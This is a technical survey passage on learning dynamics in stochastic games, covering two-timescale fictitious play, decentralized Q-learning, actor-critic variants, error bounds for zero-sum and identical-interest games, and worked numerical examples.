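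Occasional random actions fix this, making even the weakest of the four conditions enough for every state to recur. But unless the random actions fade over time, they also keep the players from reaching an exact equilibrium. Players who do not know the transition probabilities need random actions anyway, as the next section explains.

### One continuation payoff for both players

Two other procedures give both players the same estimate of each state's value, with opposite signs, so the estimates cancel. The auxiliary stage games are then zero-sum throughout, and the modified Lyapunov function is unnecessary.

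The earlier procedure, from Vrieze and Tijs (1982) in *Fictitious play applied to sequences of games and discounted stochastic games*, uses greedy replies in place of the linear program that Shapley's method solves for every state in each round. As Sayin and colleagues describe it, both players reply to a common continuation payoff, which the procedure updates using only one player's estimate. Each state then has a convergent sequence of zero-sum games, and fictitious play works on such a sequence. Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics in Identical Interest and Zero Sum Stochastic Games*, call the procedure an algorithm rather than a learning rule, because it updates every state in every round, whereas someone playing the game is in one state at a time. Leslie and colleagues object that it also relies on very specific starting beliefs.

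Leslie and colleagues' own process runs in continuous time. In every state $s$ the strategies $x_s$ move towards the greedy replies at a constant rate, and the common continuation payoff $u_s$ moves at a rate that shrinks like $1/t$:

$$\frac{dx^i_s}{dt} = b^i_s - x^i_s, \qquad \frac{du_s}{dt} = \frac{f_s(x_s) - u_s}{t}.$$

Here $b^i_s$ is player $i$'s greedy reply in the auxiliary stage game and $f_s(x_s)$ is the payoff from the current strategies in that game. The continuation payoff $u_s$ is therefore the average of past auxiliary payoffs. The strategies move at a constant speed and the continuation payoffs move ever more slowly, so the gap in each auxiliary game closes and the continuation payoffs eventually follow Shapley's operator. Leslie and colleagues prove that the strategies converge to the set of equilibria.

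They also state that the continuation payoffs come within $K/t$ of the true values, for some constant $K$. This rate looks too fast. In a game with one state and one action for each player, the error $e$ in $u$ satisfies $de/dt = -(1-\gamma)e/t$, so it falls like $t^{-(1-\gamma)}$, which is $t^{-1/4}$ for $\gamma = 3/4$. In fictitious play with plain averages, $t$ corresponds to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the error falls even more slowly as rounds are played.

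A second version is closer to actual play. The game moves among its states at random times, and the players change their beliefs only about the current state, while the continuation payoffs of all states keep changing. For this version, Leslie and colleagues assume the strictest of the four conditions and show that beliefs and continuation payoffs are close to equilibrium, with high probability, over long stretches of time. In a third version, the discount factor also rises towards 1, even more slowly than the continuation payoffs change, and the estimates approach the game's values for extremely patient players.

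| | Sayin and colleagues | Vrieze and Tijs | Leslie and colleagues, actual play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of a state's worth | one for each player | one for both | one for both |
| Beliefs change | in the current state | in every state | in the current state |
| Estimates of worth change | in the current state | in every state | in every state |
| Time | rounds | rounds | continuous |

With a common continuation payoff, Leslie and colleagues' proof also covers the case where the ratio of the speeds does not fall to zero. It implies that the gap in each auxiliary game cannot settle above $2\gamma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the top speed of the continuation payoffs. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, multiplied by $1-\gamma$ as before, and the continuation payoffs move at a fixed fraction $\rho$ of the strategies' speed, then $\varepsilon$ is at most $2\rho$. For $\gamma = 3/4$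 the bound is therefore $3\rho$. At $\rho = 0.01$ the gap ends at no more than 0.03. At $\rho = 1$ the bound is 3, which is uninformative because the gap can never exceed 2.

Baudin and Laraki prove a result of the same form for a broad family of such processes. Play approaches strategies from which no player can gain more than a constant times the limiting ratio. To reach an exact equilibrium, their procedure for zero-sum games keeps the ratio fixed for a computed number of rounds, halves it, and repeats. The known proofs for discounted zero-sum stochastic games stop working when fictitious play runs at one speed, but play may still converge. The closest published failure is a 2007 example by Schoenmakers, Flesch and Thuijsman, cited by both Sayin and colleagues and Leslie and colleagues. It has two states and two actions per player, and fictitious play need not converge in it when players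 care about long-run average payoffs rather than discounted ones. In games with identical interests, one speed is enough, as a later section shows.

### Do two speeds amount to hidden coordination?

Ozdaglar and colleagues criticise many algorithms for zero-sum stochastic games for requiring opponents to cooperate in order to learn. In some, one player waits while the other updates many times. In a policy-gradient method that Daskalakis and others published in 2020, both players learn at once but one takes larger steps, so they must agree on which of them that is. Fictitious play with two timescales avoids this cooperation, because both players follow the same rule and each updates its own two beliefs at different speeds. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later gave a finite-sample guarantee for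 a related rule that keeps this symmetry.

Sayin and colleagues do assume, though, that both players use the same pair of step-size sequences. The proof relies on this because the stage payoffs cancel in the sum of the two tables only if both players give them the same weight. If Player 1 updates with $\beta = 0.1$ and Player 2 with $\beta = 0.2$, and a joint action pays them 1 and −1, two tables that start at zero sum to −0.1 after one update.

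Each player's beliefs must also change faster than the other player's table, because the opponent's behaviour depends on that table. Suppose Player 1 uses $\alpha = c^{-0.9}$ and $\beta = 1/c$, while Player 2 uses $\alpha = c^{-0.51}$ and $\beta = c^{-0.6}$. Each player satisfies the condition on its own two step sizes, but Player 2's table moves faster than Player 1's beliefs by a factor that grows like $c^{0.3}$, which is about 16 after 10,000 visits. Player 1's beliefs then can't keep up with Player 2's behaviour, and the proof step that treats the Q-functions as fixed no longer applies.

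The players must therefore share a convention about what counts as slow. They need no messages or assigned roles, and each can adopt the convention without knowing anything about the other. This is much less than the other methods require, but it is still a demand, particularly on opponents who may not want to help each other learn. *Convergence Of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics In Zero-sum Stochastic Games* weakens the requirement. Its abstract reports that players with different parameters, or with different knowledge of the game, still reach equilibrium when every state can lead to every other and the discount factor is small enough. So the convention matters least to impatient players, who give little weight to continuation payoffs.

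A player may not want to follow the convention. Leslie and colleagues note that their results, like most in this field, assume that all players use the same rule. They say they know of no results for stochastic games in which a learner does well without knowing the other players' rules. The rule also leaves a player as predictable as ordinary fictitious play does, so an opponent who understands the rule and knows the player's payoffs could exploit that player.

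## Learning when transitions are unknown or opponents unseen

The convergence theorem for two-speed fictitious play assumes that players know their own payoffs and every transition probability, and that they see each other's actions. Players without this information must learn what their actions do by trying them. In zero-sum games they still end up near an equilibrium, but the error grows with the amount of experimenting, and most of the proven bounds on it are too loose to be useful.

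### Sampling the next state

Suppose a player still sees the opponent's actions but knows neither its own payoffs nor the transition probabilities. It can form its belief about the opponent exactly as before, since that belief depends on neither. The Q-function is harder, because its update averages the estimated values of all possible next states. Sayin and colleagues replace the average with a sample, as in Q-learning. After the joint action $a$ in state $s$, Player 1 receives $r$, sees the next state $s'$, and changes one entry of its table:

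$$\hat Q^1(s,a) \leftarrow \hat Q^1(s,a) + \beta_n\big(r + \gamma\, \hat v^1(s') - \hat Q^1(s,a)\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the players have taken $a$ in $s$, and $\hat v^1(s')$ is still what Player 1 expects from its greedy reply in $s'$.

Sampling the next state gives the right target on average. In the worked visit of the previous section, the pair top and left gave a payoff of 1 and led with equal probability to a state worth 0.75 or one worth 1.25. A player who knows these probabilities moves the entry for that pair towards 1.75, while a player who samples moves it towards 1.5625 half the time and 1.9375 the other half, which also averages 1.75.

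But the sampling player updates the entry only when the players choose top and left. In that visit Player 1 chose bottom, so its estimate for top would not have changed. A greedy player may never correct an entry that starts too low, so each player takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$. The players then reach a joint action that neither currently favours only if both explore in the same visit. With four actions each and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a particular pair of this kind has probability $(0.02/4)^2$, or once in 40,000 visits to the state on average.

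Sampling also puts stricter conditions on the step sizes. The earlier theorem needs both $\alpha$ (for beliefs) and $\beta$ (for the table) to shrink with infinite sums, and $\beta/\alpha$ to go to zero. Now the squares of both must also have finite sums, so that the noise from sampled states and random moves averages out. The other new condition concerns counting. The step for a belief depends on the number of visits to the state, while the step for a table entry depends on how often one joint action has occurred there, which may be a small fraction $m$ of the visits. A rarely updated entry can therefore still be taking large steps when the beliefs have almost stopped moving. To prevent this in the long run, Sayin and colleagues require

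$$\frac{\beta_{\lfloor mc \rfloor}}{\alpha_c} \to 0 \quad \text{for every fraction } 0 < m \le 1.$$

Step sizes of $c^{-\rho_\alpha}$ and $c^{-\rho_\beta}$ with $1/2 < \rho_\alpha < \rho_\beta \le 1$ meet both conditions, but the ratio can take very many visits to become small. With exponents 0.51 and 1, and a joint action that occurs once in 40,000 visits, the ratio is about $40{,}000\,c^{-0.49}$, which first drops below 1 after about 2.5 billion visits.

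### A bound that excludes nothing

Players who keep exploring at a fixed rate reach only the neighbourhood of an equilibrium. Sayin and colleagues prove that each player's estimate of a state's value ends within

$$\varepsilon D\,\frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad D = \frac{\max|r^1| + \max|r^2|}{1-\gamma},$$

of its equilibrium value. Take payoffs between −1 and 1, $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$. Then $D = 10$ and the bound is 11.25. With these payoffs, no two possible values are more than 10 apart, so the guarantee is empty.

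The proof reaches 11.25 by stacking worst cases on top of each other:

1. Random moves add up to $\varepsilon D = 0.2$ to the sum of what the two players expect to earn, which ought to be zero.
2. The players feed this error back into their tables through the continuation payoffs, which can multiply it by $1/(1-\gamma) = 5$. The two tables, which should cancel, may therefore add up to 1.
3. Each player's value estimate can then miss the value of its own auxiliary stage game by 2.25.
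4. Shapley's operator passes that error on from stage to stage, which allows an error of $0.8 \times 2.25/0.2 = 9$ in the Q-function.
5. Adding the 2.25 again gives 11.25 for the value estimates.

The proof contains a free constant $\lambda$ between 1 and $1/\gamma$, and the final formula sets it to the upper limit. Taking $\lambda$ close to 1 instead lowers 11.25 to 9, which is still nearly vacuous.

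The corresponding bound on what a player could gain by deviating from the limiting beliefs is 202.5, although the largest possible gain is 10. Since the bound is proportional to $\varepsilon$, players could reduce it to 1 by exploring at a rate of about 0.0001, but then a joint action that neither player favours would come up only once in 1.6 billion visits.

The rule did much better than this when Sayin and colleagues simulated a game with three states, four actions per player, and the same discount factor and exploration rate. Both players' value estimates approached the equilibrium values, though more slowly and noisily than when the players knew the game. One arbitrarily chosen game cannot show how bad the worst case is, but the result suggests that the bound is far too pessimistic for ordinary games.

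The players could also reach an exact equilibrium by letting their exploration fade at a suitable rate. Ozdaglar and colleagues caution that this may not work in games that rely on random moves to keep play returning to every state.

### Estimating payoffs without seeing the opponent

A player who sees only the state and its own payoff cannot count the opponent's actions. It can still estimate what each of its own actions earns. Leslie and Collins proposed a way of doing this for a single repeated game in 2005, under the name individual Q-learning. The player keeps one estimate $\hat q(a)$ per action and chooses with the smoothed reply

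$$\sigma(a) = \frac{e^{\hat q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{b} e^{\hat q(b)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. This is the strategy that maximises expected payoff plus $\tau$ times the entropy of the strategy, a measure of its randomness. After playing $a$ and receiving $r$, the player updates

$$\hat q(a) \leftarrow \hat q(a) + \frac{\alpha}{\sigma(a)}\,\big(r - \hat q(a)\big).$$

Dividing by $\sigma(a)$ compensates for how rarely the player tries some actions. Suppose it plays top with probability 0.9 and bottom with probability 0.1, both estimates are 0.5 too low, and $\alpha = 0.01$. The expected correction per round is 0.0045 for top and 0.0005 for bottom without the division, and 0.005 for both with it. The division also adds noise, since each update for bottom moves the estimate ten times as far.

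The equal rates matter because the opponent's play keeps changing. Suppose the opponent has recently switched from left to right. Without the division, the estimate for top already reflects an opponent who plays right, while the estimate for bottom still reflects one who plays left. The player is then comparing payoffs against different opponent behavior. With equal rates, both estimates average over the same stretch of the opponent's play, so apart from noise they equal the payoffs against a single belief about that play. The player in effect runs fictitious play with smoothed replies, although it never sees the opponent act. Ozdaglar and colleagues note that without the division, convergence is not guaranteed, even in zero-sum games.

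With it, strategies converge in two-player zero-sum games and in games with identical payoffs, as long as the estimates stay bounded. The limit is a Nash distribution, in which each player's strategy is a smoothed reply to the other's. It is close to an equilibrium when the temperature $\tau$ is low. The entropy of a strategy over $m$ actions is at most $\log m$, so a smoothed reply earns at most $\tau \log m$ less than the best one, or about 0.14 less for four actions and $\tau = 0.1$.

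### Payoff-only learning with several states

Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, carried the method over to stochastic games. For each state, a player keeps an estimate $\hat q(s,a)$ for each of its own actions and a separate estimate $\hat v(s)$ of the state's value:

$$\hat q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat q(s,a) + \min\Big\{1, \frac{\alpha}{\sigma(a|s)}\Big\}\big(r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') - \hat q(s,a)\big),$$

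$$\hat v(s) \leftarrow \hat v(s) + \beta\Big(\sum_a \sigma(a|s)\,\hat q(s,a) - \hat v(s)\Big).$$

The cap of 1 on the step keeps the estimates bounded. As in fictitious play with states, $\beta$ shrinks faster than $\alpha$.

The separate value estimate plays the same role as the earlier, slowly changing table. A payoff-only player cannot keep a table over joint actions, but its value estimates and the game's payoffs and transitions determine one, $r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\hat v(s')$. While $\hat v$ barely changes, this implied table barely changes too, so the estimates $\hat q$ have time to adjust to the opponent's current behaviour. The two players' implied tables need not sum to zero, and the proof handles this much as the earlier one did. A player also needs less memory. With ten actions each, it stores 11 numbers per state instead of a table of 100 and a belief.

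At a constant temperature, the value estimates end within $\tau \log(m_1 m_2)\, g(\gamma)$ of the equilibrium values, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the numbers of actions and

$$g(\gamma) = \frac{2 + \lambda - \lambda\gamma}{(1-\lambda\gamma)(1-\gamma)}, \qquad 1 < \lambda < 1/\gamma.$$

For $\gamma = 0.8$, $g$ is at least 55, so with four actions each the bound is at least $152\tau$. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the bound is informative only when the temperature is below about 0.066. At that temperature, a player picks an action whose estimated value is 1 below the best, a tenth of the possible range of values, about once in four million visits. Lowering the temperature tightens the bound but gives the learner less data, as lowering the exploration rate does in fictitious play.

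The players can reach the exact equilibrium values if they lower the temperature to zero very slowly. The corrected step $\alpha/\sigma$ must still go to zero, and an action's probability $\sigma$ can be as low as roughly $e^{-2V/\tau}$, where $V$ is the largest possible discounted sum of payoffs. Because $\alpha$ shrinks like a power of the number of visits $c$, the temperature can shrink no faster than a constant divided by $\log c$. This version also requires every state to stay within reach whatever the players do. With a constant temperature, one sequence of actions leading to each state is enough.

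Sayin and colleagues simulated both versions on games with five states, three actions per player and $\gamma = 0.6$, with 20 runs each. In both, the value estimates settled at or near the equilibrium values. In the version with a vanishing temperature, $\tau$ started at 0.07 and would have taken about $10^{98}$ visits to halve, so the simulation in effect tested a low, constant temperature. The proven error bound at 0.07 is at least 2.3, on a range of 5, so here too the players did much better than the theory guarantees.

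The rule is also rational in Bowling and Veloso's sense, up to a similar error, if the opponent settles on a strategy that gives every action positive probability.

### How many samples it takes

None of these results includes a rate. Chen and colleagues obtained one by smoothing twice. In a one-state game, each player keeps a strategy $\pi$ as well as the estimates $\hat q$, plays from $\pi$, and moves it a small step towards the smoothed reply:

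$$\pi \leftarrow \pi + \beta\,\big(\sigma(\hat q) - \pi\big).$$

It updates $\hat q$ for the action it played, without dividing by the probability of that action. The small steps make this correction unnecessary by keeping the strategy from changing abruptly before the estimates adjust. The two step sizes differ only by a constant factor, so a one-state game needs no separation of timescales.

With several states, the rule has two loops. In the inner loop, both players hold their value estimates fixed and run the one-state rule on the auxiliary stage games. In the outer loop, they update the value estimates using an approximate version of Shapley's iteration. The players generate all the data in one run of the game, without restarts.

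Reducing the equilibrium gap to $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ samples in one-state games and $1/\epsilon^2$ in stochastic games, ignoring logarithmic factors and an error from the temperature.

The nested loops avoid one source of delay in the two-speed rules. For $\gamma = 0.8$, value estimates that move by steps of $1/c$ can need 32 times as many visits to halve their error. Shapley's iteration multiplies the error by 0.8 in every round, so it needs only a little over three outer rounds, though each inner loop also needs its own samples. However, the nested loops require closer coordination than a common pair of step sizes does. Both players have to start and end their inner loops together, because an opponent who revised its values midway would change its behaviour in a game that the other player treats as fixed.

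The earlier Lyapunov function shows that the players' two value estimates sum to zero in the limit, but not how quickly. To bound the rate, Chen and colleagues track this sum separately, alongside the errors in the values, the strategies and the $\hat q$ estimates. Each of these errors affects the others, so they first derive a crude bound on all of them and then substitute it back into the inequalities to get a sharper one.

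The main reservation about these rates is that more data does not reduce the error from the temperature. Lowering the temperature does, but the analysis relies on a lower bound on every action's probability, and this bound drops exponentially as the temperature falls. In a one-state game with two actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, the bound is about 0.018 at $\tau = 0.5$ and about two in a billion at $\tau = 0.1$. A rate of $1/\epsilon^2$ at a fixed temperature therefore does not imply the same rate for reaching an exact equilibrium.

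### Three speeds and greedy replies

Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, replace the smoothed reply with a greedy one plus random exploration. In reinforcement learning, an actor is the part of a learner that chooses actions and a critic is the part that estimates their worth. Their learner has one actor and two critics, each with its own step size:

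$$\begin{aligned}
\text{fast critic:}\quad & \hat q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat q(s,a) + \frac{\lambda_k}{\pi(a|s)}\big(r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') - \hat q(s,a)\big)\\
\text{actor:}\quad & \pi(s) \leftarrow \pi(s) + \alpha_k\big(b_\varepsilon(s) - \pi(s)\big)\\
\text{slow critic:}\quad & \hat v(s) \leftarrow \hat v(s) + \beta_k\Big(\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\hat q(s,a) - \hat v(s)\Big)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $b_\varepsilon(s)$ is the strategy that, with probability $1-\varepsilon$, takes the action with the highest $\hat q$ and otherwise takes a uniformly random action. The step sizes at stage $k$ are $\lambda_k = (k+1)^{-\rho_\lambda}$, $\alpha_k = (k+1)^{-\rho_\alpha}$ and $\beta_k = 1/(k+1)$, with $1/2 < \rho_\lambda < \rho_\alpha < 1$.

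The opponent's strategy barely changes while the fast critic learns, so the critic's estimates come to match what each action earns against that strategy. The actor can then move towards a nearly correct greedy reply. The slow critic changes most slowly, so the auxiliary stage games stay almost fixed while the other two parts update.

Every action keeps a probability of at least $\varepsilon/m$, where $m$ is the number of actions, so the fast critic never divides by less than that. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and four actions, this minimum is 0.005. It shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, whereas the minimum probability under a smoothed reply shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls. However, the actor and the slow critic update their entries for every state at every stage. Baudin and Laraki object that Vrieze and Tijs's procedure updates states nobody is visiting, and the same objection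 applies to this rule.

Donmez and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games the gain from deviating alone is eventually at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon \max|r|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With payoffs up to 1, $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this is 1.0, against 202.5 for fictitious play with sampled transitions. The improvement comes largely from treating exploration as part of the game. If a random action sometimes replaces each player's chosen one, the players are in effect playing a slightly different stochastic game with noisier payoffs and transitions, and greedy players reach an exact equilibrium of that game. The only remaining loss is what a player could gain by no longer exploring. In each stage, a random move happens with probability 0.02 and loses at most 10, the full range of values, so the discounted sum of these losses is at most $0.2/(1-0.8) = 1$.

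The table compares the bounds on the gain from deviating when payoffs lie between −1 and 1, each player has four actions, and $\gamma = 0.8$. With these values, no gain can exceed 10.

| Rule | Sees opponent's actions | Bound on the gain | Bound is informative when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sayin and colleagues, fictitious play with sampling | yes | $10{,}125\,\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon < 0.001$ |
| Sayin and colleagues, decentralized Q-learning | no | at least $2{,}700\,\tau$ | $\tau < 0.004$ |
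| Donmez and colleagues | no | $50\,\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon < 0.2$ |

The rule that uses less information has the better guarantee, but it requires a stronger assumption about the game: every state must be reachable from every other in a single stage, whatever the players do. Donmez and colleagues only sketch the zero-sum proof, which mostly follows the earlier ones.

Their new result covers games with identical interests and any number of players, with the same bound. Shapley's operator does not help outside zero-sum games, so the proof instead shows that the players' common payoff almost never falls. When the actor moves towards $b_\varepsilon$, the expected payoff according to $\hat q$ cannot drop, since $b_\varepsilon$ is the best strategy that respects the floor on probabilities. Moving towards a smoothed reply can lower it. For example, if $\hat q$ is 1 for one action and 0 for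 the other and $\tau = 1$, the smoothed reply plays the better action with probability 0.73, so a player who already plays that action with probability 0.9 would reduce their expected payoff by moving towards the smoothed reply.

The payoff can still drop because the players' estimates are imperfect, and the proof needs these drops to have a finite total. Donmez and colleagues therefore also require $\rho_\alpha \ge \tfrac{3}{2}\rho_\lambda$ and $\rho_\alpha + \rho_\lambda > \tfrac{3}{2}$, which allows only a narrow range of values. For example, $\rho_\alpha = 0.95$ and $\rho_\lambda = 0.6$ satisfy both conditions, but $\rho_\alpha = 0.9$ and $\rho_\lambda = 0.6$ fail the second because their sum is exactly $\tfrac{3}{2}$.

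In their proof, Donmez and colleagues state that the difference between two players' value estimates shrinks like $1/k$, which looks wrong. In a game with one state, an early difference shrinks only like $k^{-(1-\gamma)}$, which is $k^{-0.2}$ for $\gamma = 0.8$. The rest of the proof seems to hold if $\rho_\alpha > \gamma$, but the theorem does not include this condition. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the condition would require the actor's step size to shrink almost as fast as the slow critic's.

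Donmez and colleagues tested the rule on random games with three states and three actions per player, over ten million stages and ten trials, with $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.002$. The gap fell below the proven limit of 0.1 in both a two-player zero-sum game and a three-player game with identical interests. The rule did about as well as decentralized Q-learning in the zero-sum game, and about as well as a rule designed for shared interests in the identical-interest game.

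The step sizes in these runs did not follow the theory, however. The actor used $(k+1)^{-0.95}$ and the slow critic used $10/(k+1)$, so after the first few stages the slow critic's step size was four to nine times the actor's. It would become smaller than the actor's only after about $10^{20}$ stages. The experiment is therefore evidence that the rule works on small random games even without the separation of speeds that the proof requires.

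### When each player controls its own transitions

All these rules need play to keep returning to every joint state, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of players. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) avoids this by restricting the game so that each player has its own local state, which only its own actions influence. Payoffs can still depend on everyone's states and actions, as when robots move independently but compete for the same resources. The other players' learning then changes a player's payoffs but never its transition probabilities, which removes one of the two sources of non-stationarity.

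Players see only their own local states and payoffs, and they maximise their long-run average payoff instead of a discounted sum. Each player estimates its own transition probabilities and keeps a set of models consistent with its data, which it revises only when one of its counts has doubled. After every stage it takes a small step towards strategies that have given higher payoffs, instead of jumping to a greedy reply. Players no longer need to signal to each other when to update, as they did in an earlier version of this approach. The learning time depends on how long each player takes to cover its own states. With ten players and five local states each, a player has to cover five states instead of almost ten million joint ones.

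For arbitrary payoffs, Etesami bounds each player's average regret, the amount per stage by which the best fixed stationary strategy would have beaten its actual play. This bound falls like $T^{-1/2}$ over $T$ stages, up to logarithmic factors. When every player's regret is small, the history of play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint behaviour that no player could improve on by committing in advance to a fixed strategy of its own. This is weaker than a stationary equilibrium because the players' choices may be correlated. To show that strategies approach a stationary equilibrium, Etesami has to assume that the game is variationally stable, meaning roughly that the directions in which players can improve their payoffs point, on the whole, towards the equilibrium.

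## Games with shared interests, and classes in between

In a one-state game where all players receive the same payoff, greedy replies raise that payoff and the players' beliefs approach an equilibrium. With several states, the players still have the same interests, but convergence is harder to prove and the payoff at the equilibrium they reach can be low.

### A shared payoff with three equilibria

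One example is a game with two states and two players who always receive the same reward, with $\gamma = 3/4$. In state 1, each player chooses to keep or send. In state 2, neither player has a choice.

| State | Joint action | Each player earns | Chance that the next state is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both keep | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | one keeps, one sends | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | both send | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | none | 3 | 0.9 |

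State 1 is worth 8.1 if both players always send and 5.5 if both always keep. Both pairs of strategies are equilibria, because a player who sends alone gives up 1 without making state 2 more likely, and a player who keeps alone cuts the chance of reaching state 2 from 0.9 to 0.1. In a third equilibrium, each player sends about 23% of the time, and state 1 is worth about 4.75.

In zero-sum games, Shapley's operator pulls the players' estimates to a single set of values. No contraction can do the same here, because a contraction has only one fixed point and this game has three sets of equilibrium values. Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2022), in *Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller*, give this as one of the main obstacles to a convergence proof. If the players could choose jointly, they would act as a single agent, and the usual contraction would lead them to 8.1. Independent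 learners cannot do this because they do not know that their interests coincide.

A player's payoff may also fail to be concave, or even quasi-concave, in its own strategy. Suppose a single player in state A can stay, earning 0, or lose 1 by moving to state B. From B it can return to A for a payoff of 0 or go on to C, which is worth 2. With $\gamma = 3/4$, never leaving A is worth 0, and always going through to C is worth $-1 + (3/4)^2 \times 2 = 0.125$. Choosing each action with probability 1/2 at every step is worth about −0.45, less than either of these strategies, because the player often loses 1 and then turns back. A player who always starts in A and changes its strategy in small steps can stay there forever, because moving to B looks bad as long as it would then turn back, and it never visits B to learn that going on to C is better.

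Baudin and Laraki cite this lack of concavity as a reason to distrust gradient methods, and they extend fictitious play instead.

### Averages of actions and averages of payoffs

Their rule keeps two estimates for each state $s$. The first, $x_s$, lists the average past play of every player in that state. The second, $u_s$, is an estimate of what the state is worth. Together they give the payoff from average play in the auxiliary stage game,

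$$f_s(x_s) = r(s,x_s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,x_s)\,u_{s'}.$$

In the current state, each player makes a greedy reply to the others' averages. Everyone then updates the average for that state, and the estimates for all states:

$$u_s \leftarrow u_s + \frac{\alpha_n}{\sigma_n}\big(f_s(x_s) - u_s\big), \qquad \sigma_n = \alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_n.$$

The weights $\alpha_n$ lie between 0 and 1 and never increase, and the steps $\alpha_n/\sigma_n$ have an infinite sum. If every weight is 1, the step is $1/n$ and the estimates move at the same speed as the averages. If $\alpha_n = 1/n$, the step is about $1/(n \log n)$ and the estimates move much more slowly. In a second procedure, the players choose actions in every state in every round, so it is a way of computing equilibria rather than a way of playing.

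Baudin and Laraki prove that in games with identical interests and any number of players, both procedures converge with probability one to the set of stationary equilibria. The players must know the payoffs and transition probabilities and see each other's actions. The playing version also needs the game to be ergodic, meaning that for some fixed number of stages $T$, play that starts in any state has a positive chance of being in any other state $T$ stages later, whatever the players do. The keep-or-send game above satisfies this with $T = 1$.

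### Why the common payoff almost never falls

The proof tracks the surplus of each state, $f_s(x_s) - u_s$, which is how much more average play earns than the current estimate. The estimate rises when the surplus is positive and falls when it is negative.

Suppose the worst surplus is −1 and the step size is 0.1. Then no estimate falls by more than 0.1. The auxiliary payoffs depend on the estimates only through discounted averages, so they fall by at most 0.075, and the worst surplus rises to at least −0.975. Greedy replies can only raise the auxiliary payoffs, apart from errors of order $1/n^2$ because the players all move at once. Negative surpluses therefore shrink to zero.

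With steps of $1/n$, any estimate falls in round $n$ by at most order $n^{-1-(1-\gamma)/2}$, and these amounts have a finite sum. An estimate may still fall in some rounds, but the total of all future falls goes to zero. This property, called quasi-monotonicity, replaces the missing contraction, because a bounded sequence that has it must converge.

The proof then finishes with the argument from one-state games that the gains from greedy replies must vanish. The argument still applies because ergodicity ensures that each state is visited in at least a fixed share of all rounds.

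With shared interests, the estimates of worth can move at the same speed as the averages of actions because both push the payoff in the same direction. There is no gap between what the two players expect, whereas in a zero-sum game each change in the continuation payoffs can reopen that gap, and the players' beliefs need time to close it again. The proof needs only that the estimates of worth move no faster than the averages of actions, which holds because the weights never increase.

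Baudin and Laraki also study the continuous-time version, in which each state's estimate moves towards $f_s(x_s)$ at a rate $\alpha(t)$ and strategies move towards greedy replies. With identical interests, the process reaches an exact equilibrium for any rate that never increases and has an infinite integral, including a constant rate. In zero-sum games, it is guaranteed to reach an exact equilibrium only if $\alpha(t)$ also goes to zero. A rate that falls slowly to zero therefore works in both kinds of game, so a player can use it without knowing which kind it is in.

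One weakness is the assumption that all players hold the same estimate $u_s$. Baudin and Laraki relax this for plain averages. If players start with different estimates, the largest difference shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-(1-\gamma)}$, and the players still converge to equilibrium. This also holds in team games, where payoffs differ between players only by a constant. Baudin and Laraki give no rate for convergence to equilibrium itself under identical interests.

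### The first visit can decide which equilibrium

Baudin and Laraki stress that their rules reach global rather than local equilibria, meaning that no player can gain by any change to its own strategy, however large. Such an equilibrium need not be good for the players as a group.

In the keep-or-send game, the outcome can depend on where play begins. Suppose all estimates of worth start at zero, each player initially expects the other to keep or send with equal probability, and both use plain averages. If play starts in state 1, sending looks worthless because state 2 seems to be worth no more than state 1, so both players keep. Each then only ever sees the other keep, so both keep for ever and state 1 is worth 5.5.

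If play starts in state 2, the players update both estimates before they have to choose an action. After one round, they estimate that state 2 is worth 2.75 more than state 1. Both sending is then worth 1.65 more than a mismatch, while both keeping is worth only 1 more. So when they first reach state 1, both send, and they continue to send. State 1 is then worth 8.1.

Players in the bad equilibrium learn that state 2 is worth 5 more than state 1, and their estimates show that both sending would be worth 7.5, against 5.5 for both keeping. They still keep, because a player gains from sending only if it expects its partner to send more than a quarter of the time, and an exploration rate of 0.1 makes the partner send only 5% of the time. The climbing game has the same problem in a single state.

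A poor equilibrium is easier to leave when the better one has a much larger reward. If the reward in state 2 were 100 instead of 3, keeping would still be an equilibrium, with a value of 78 compared with 270 for sending. But a player would switch to sending once it expected its partner to send more than 0.7% of the time, and an exploration rate of 0.02 would be enough to cause this.

### One player controls the state

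In the two-speed rule for zero-sum games, each player keeps its own table, so the players don't need a common estimate. Each player values a state by what its greedy reply would earn there. Baudin and Laraki left open whether this rule converges when players have identical interests, because the players' tables become different over time.

Suppose that in some state, an outcome where both players send is worth 3 more than a mismatch, and one where both keep is worth 1 more. Player 1 believes Player 2 sends half the time, so it expects 1.5 from sending. Player 2 believes Player 1 sends a fifth of the time, so it expects 0.8 from keeping. The players then add different continuation payoffs to every entry that leads to this state, so their auxiliary stage games no longer have identical payoffs.

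Sayin and colleagues solve this for games in which one player's actions alone determine the transitions, but everyone's actions affect the payoffs. Any difference between two players' tables then depends only on the controller's action. If Player 1 is the controller, Player 2's entries might be 0.4 higher than Player 1's when Player 1 sends and 0.1 higher when it keeps. Player 2 cannot influence which gap applies, so it ranks its own actions as it would with Player 1's table. The players therefore behave as if their payoffs were identical, and quasi-monotonicity of the controller's table completes the proof.

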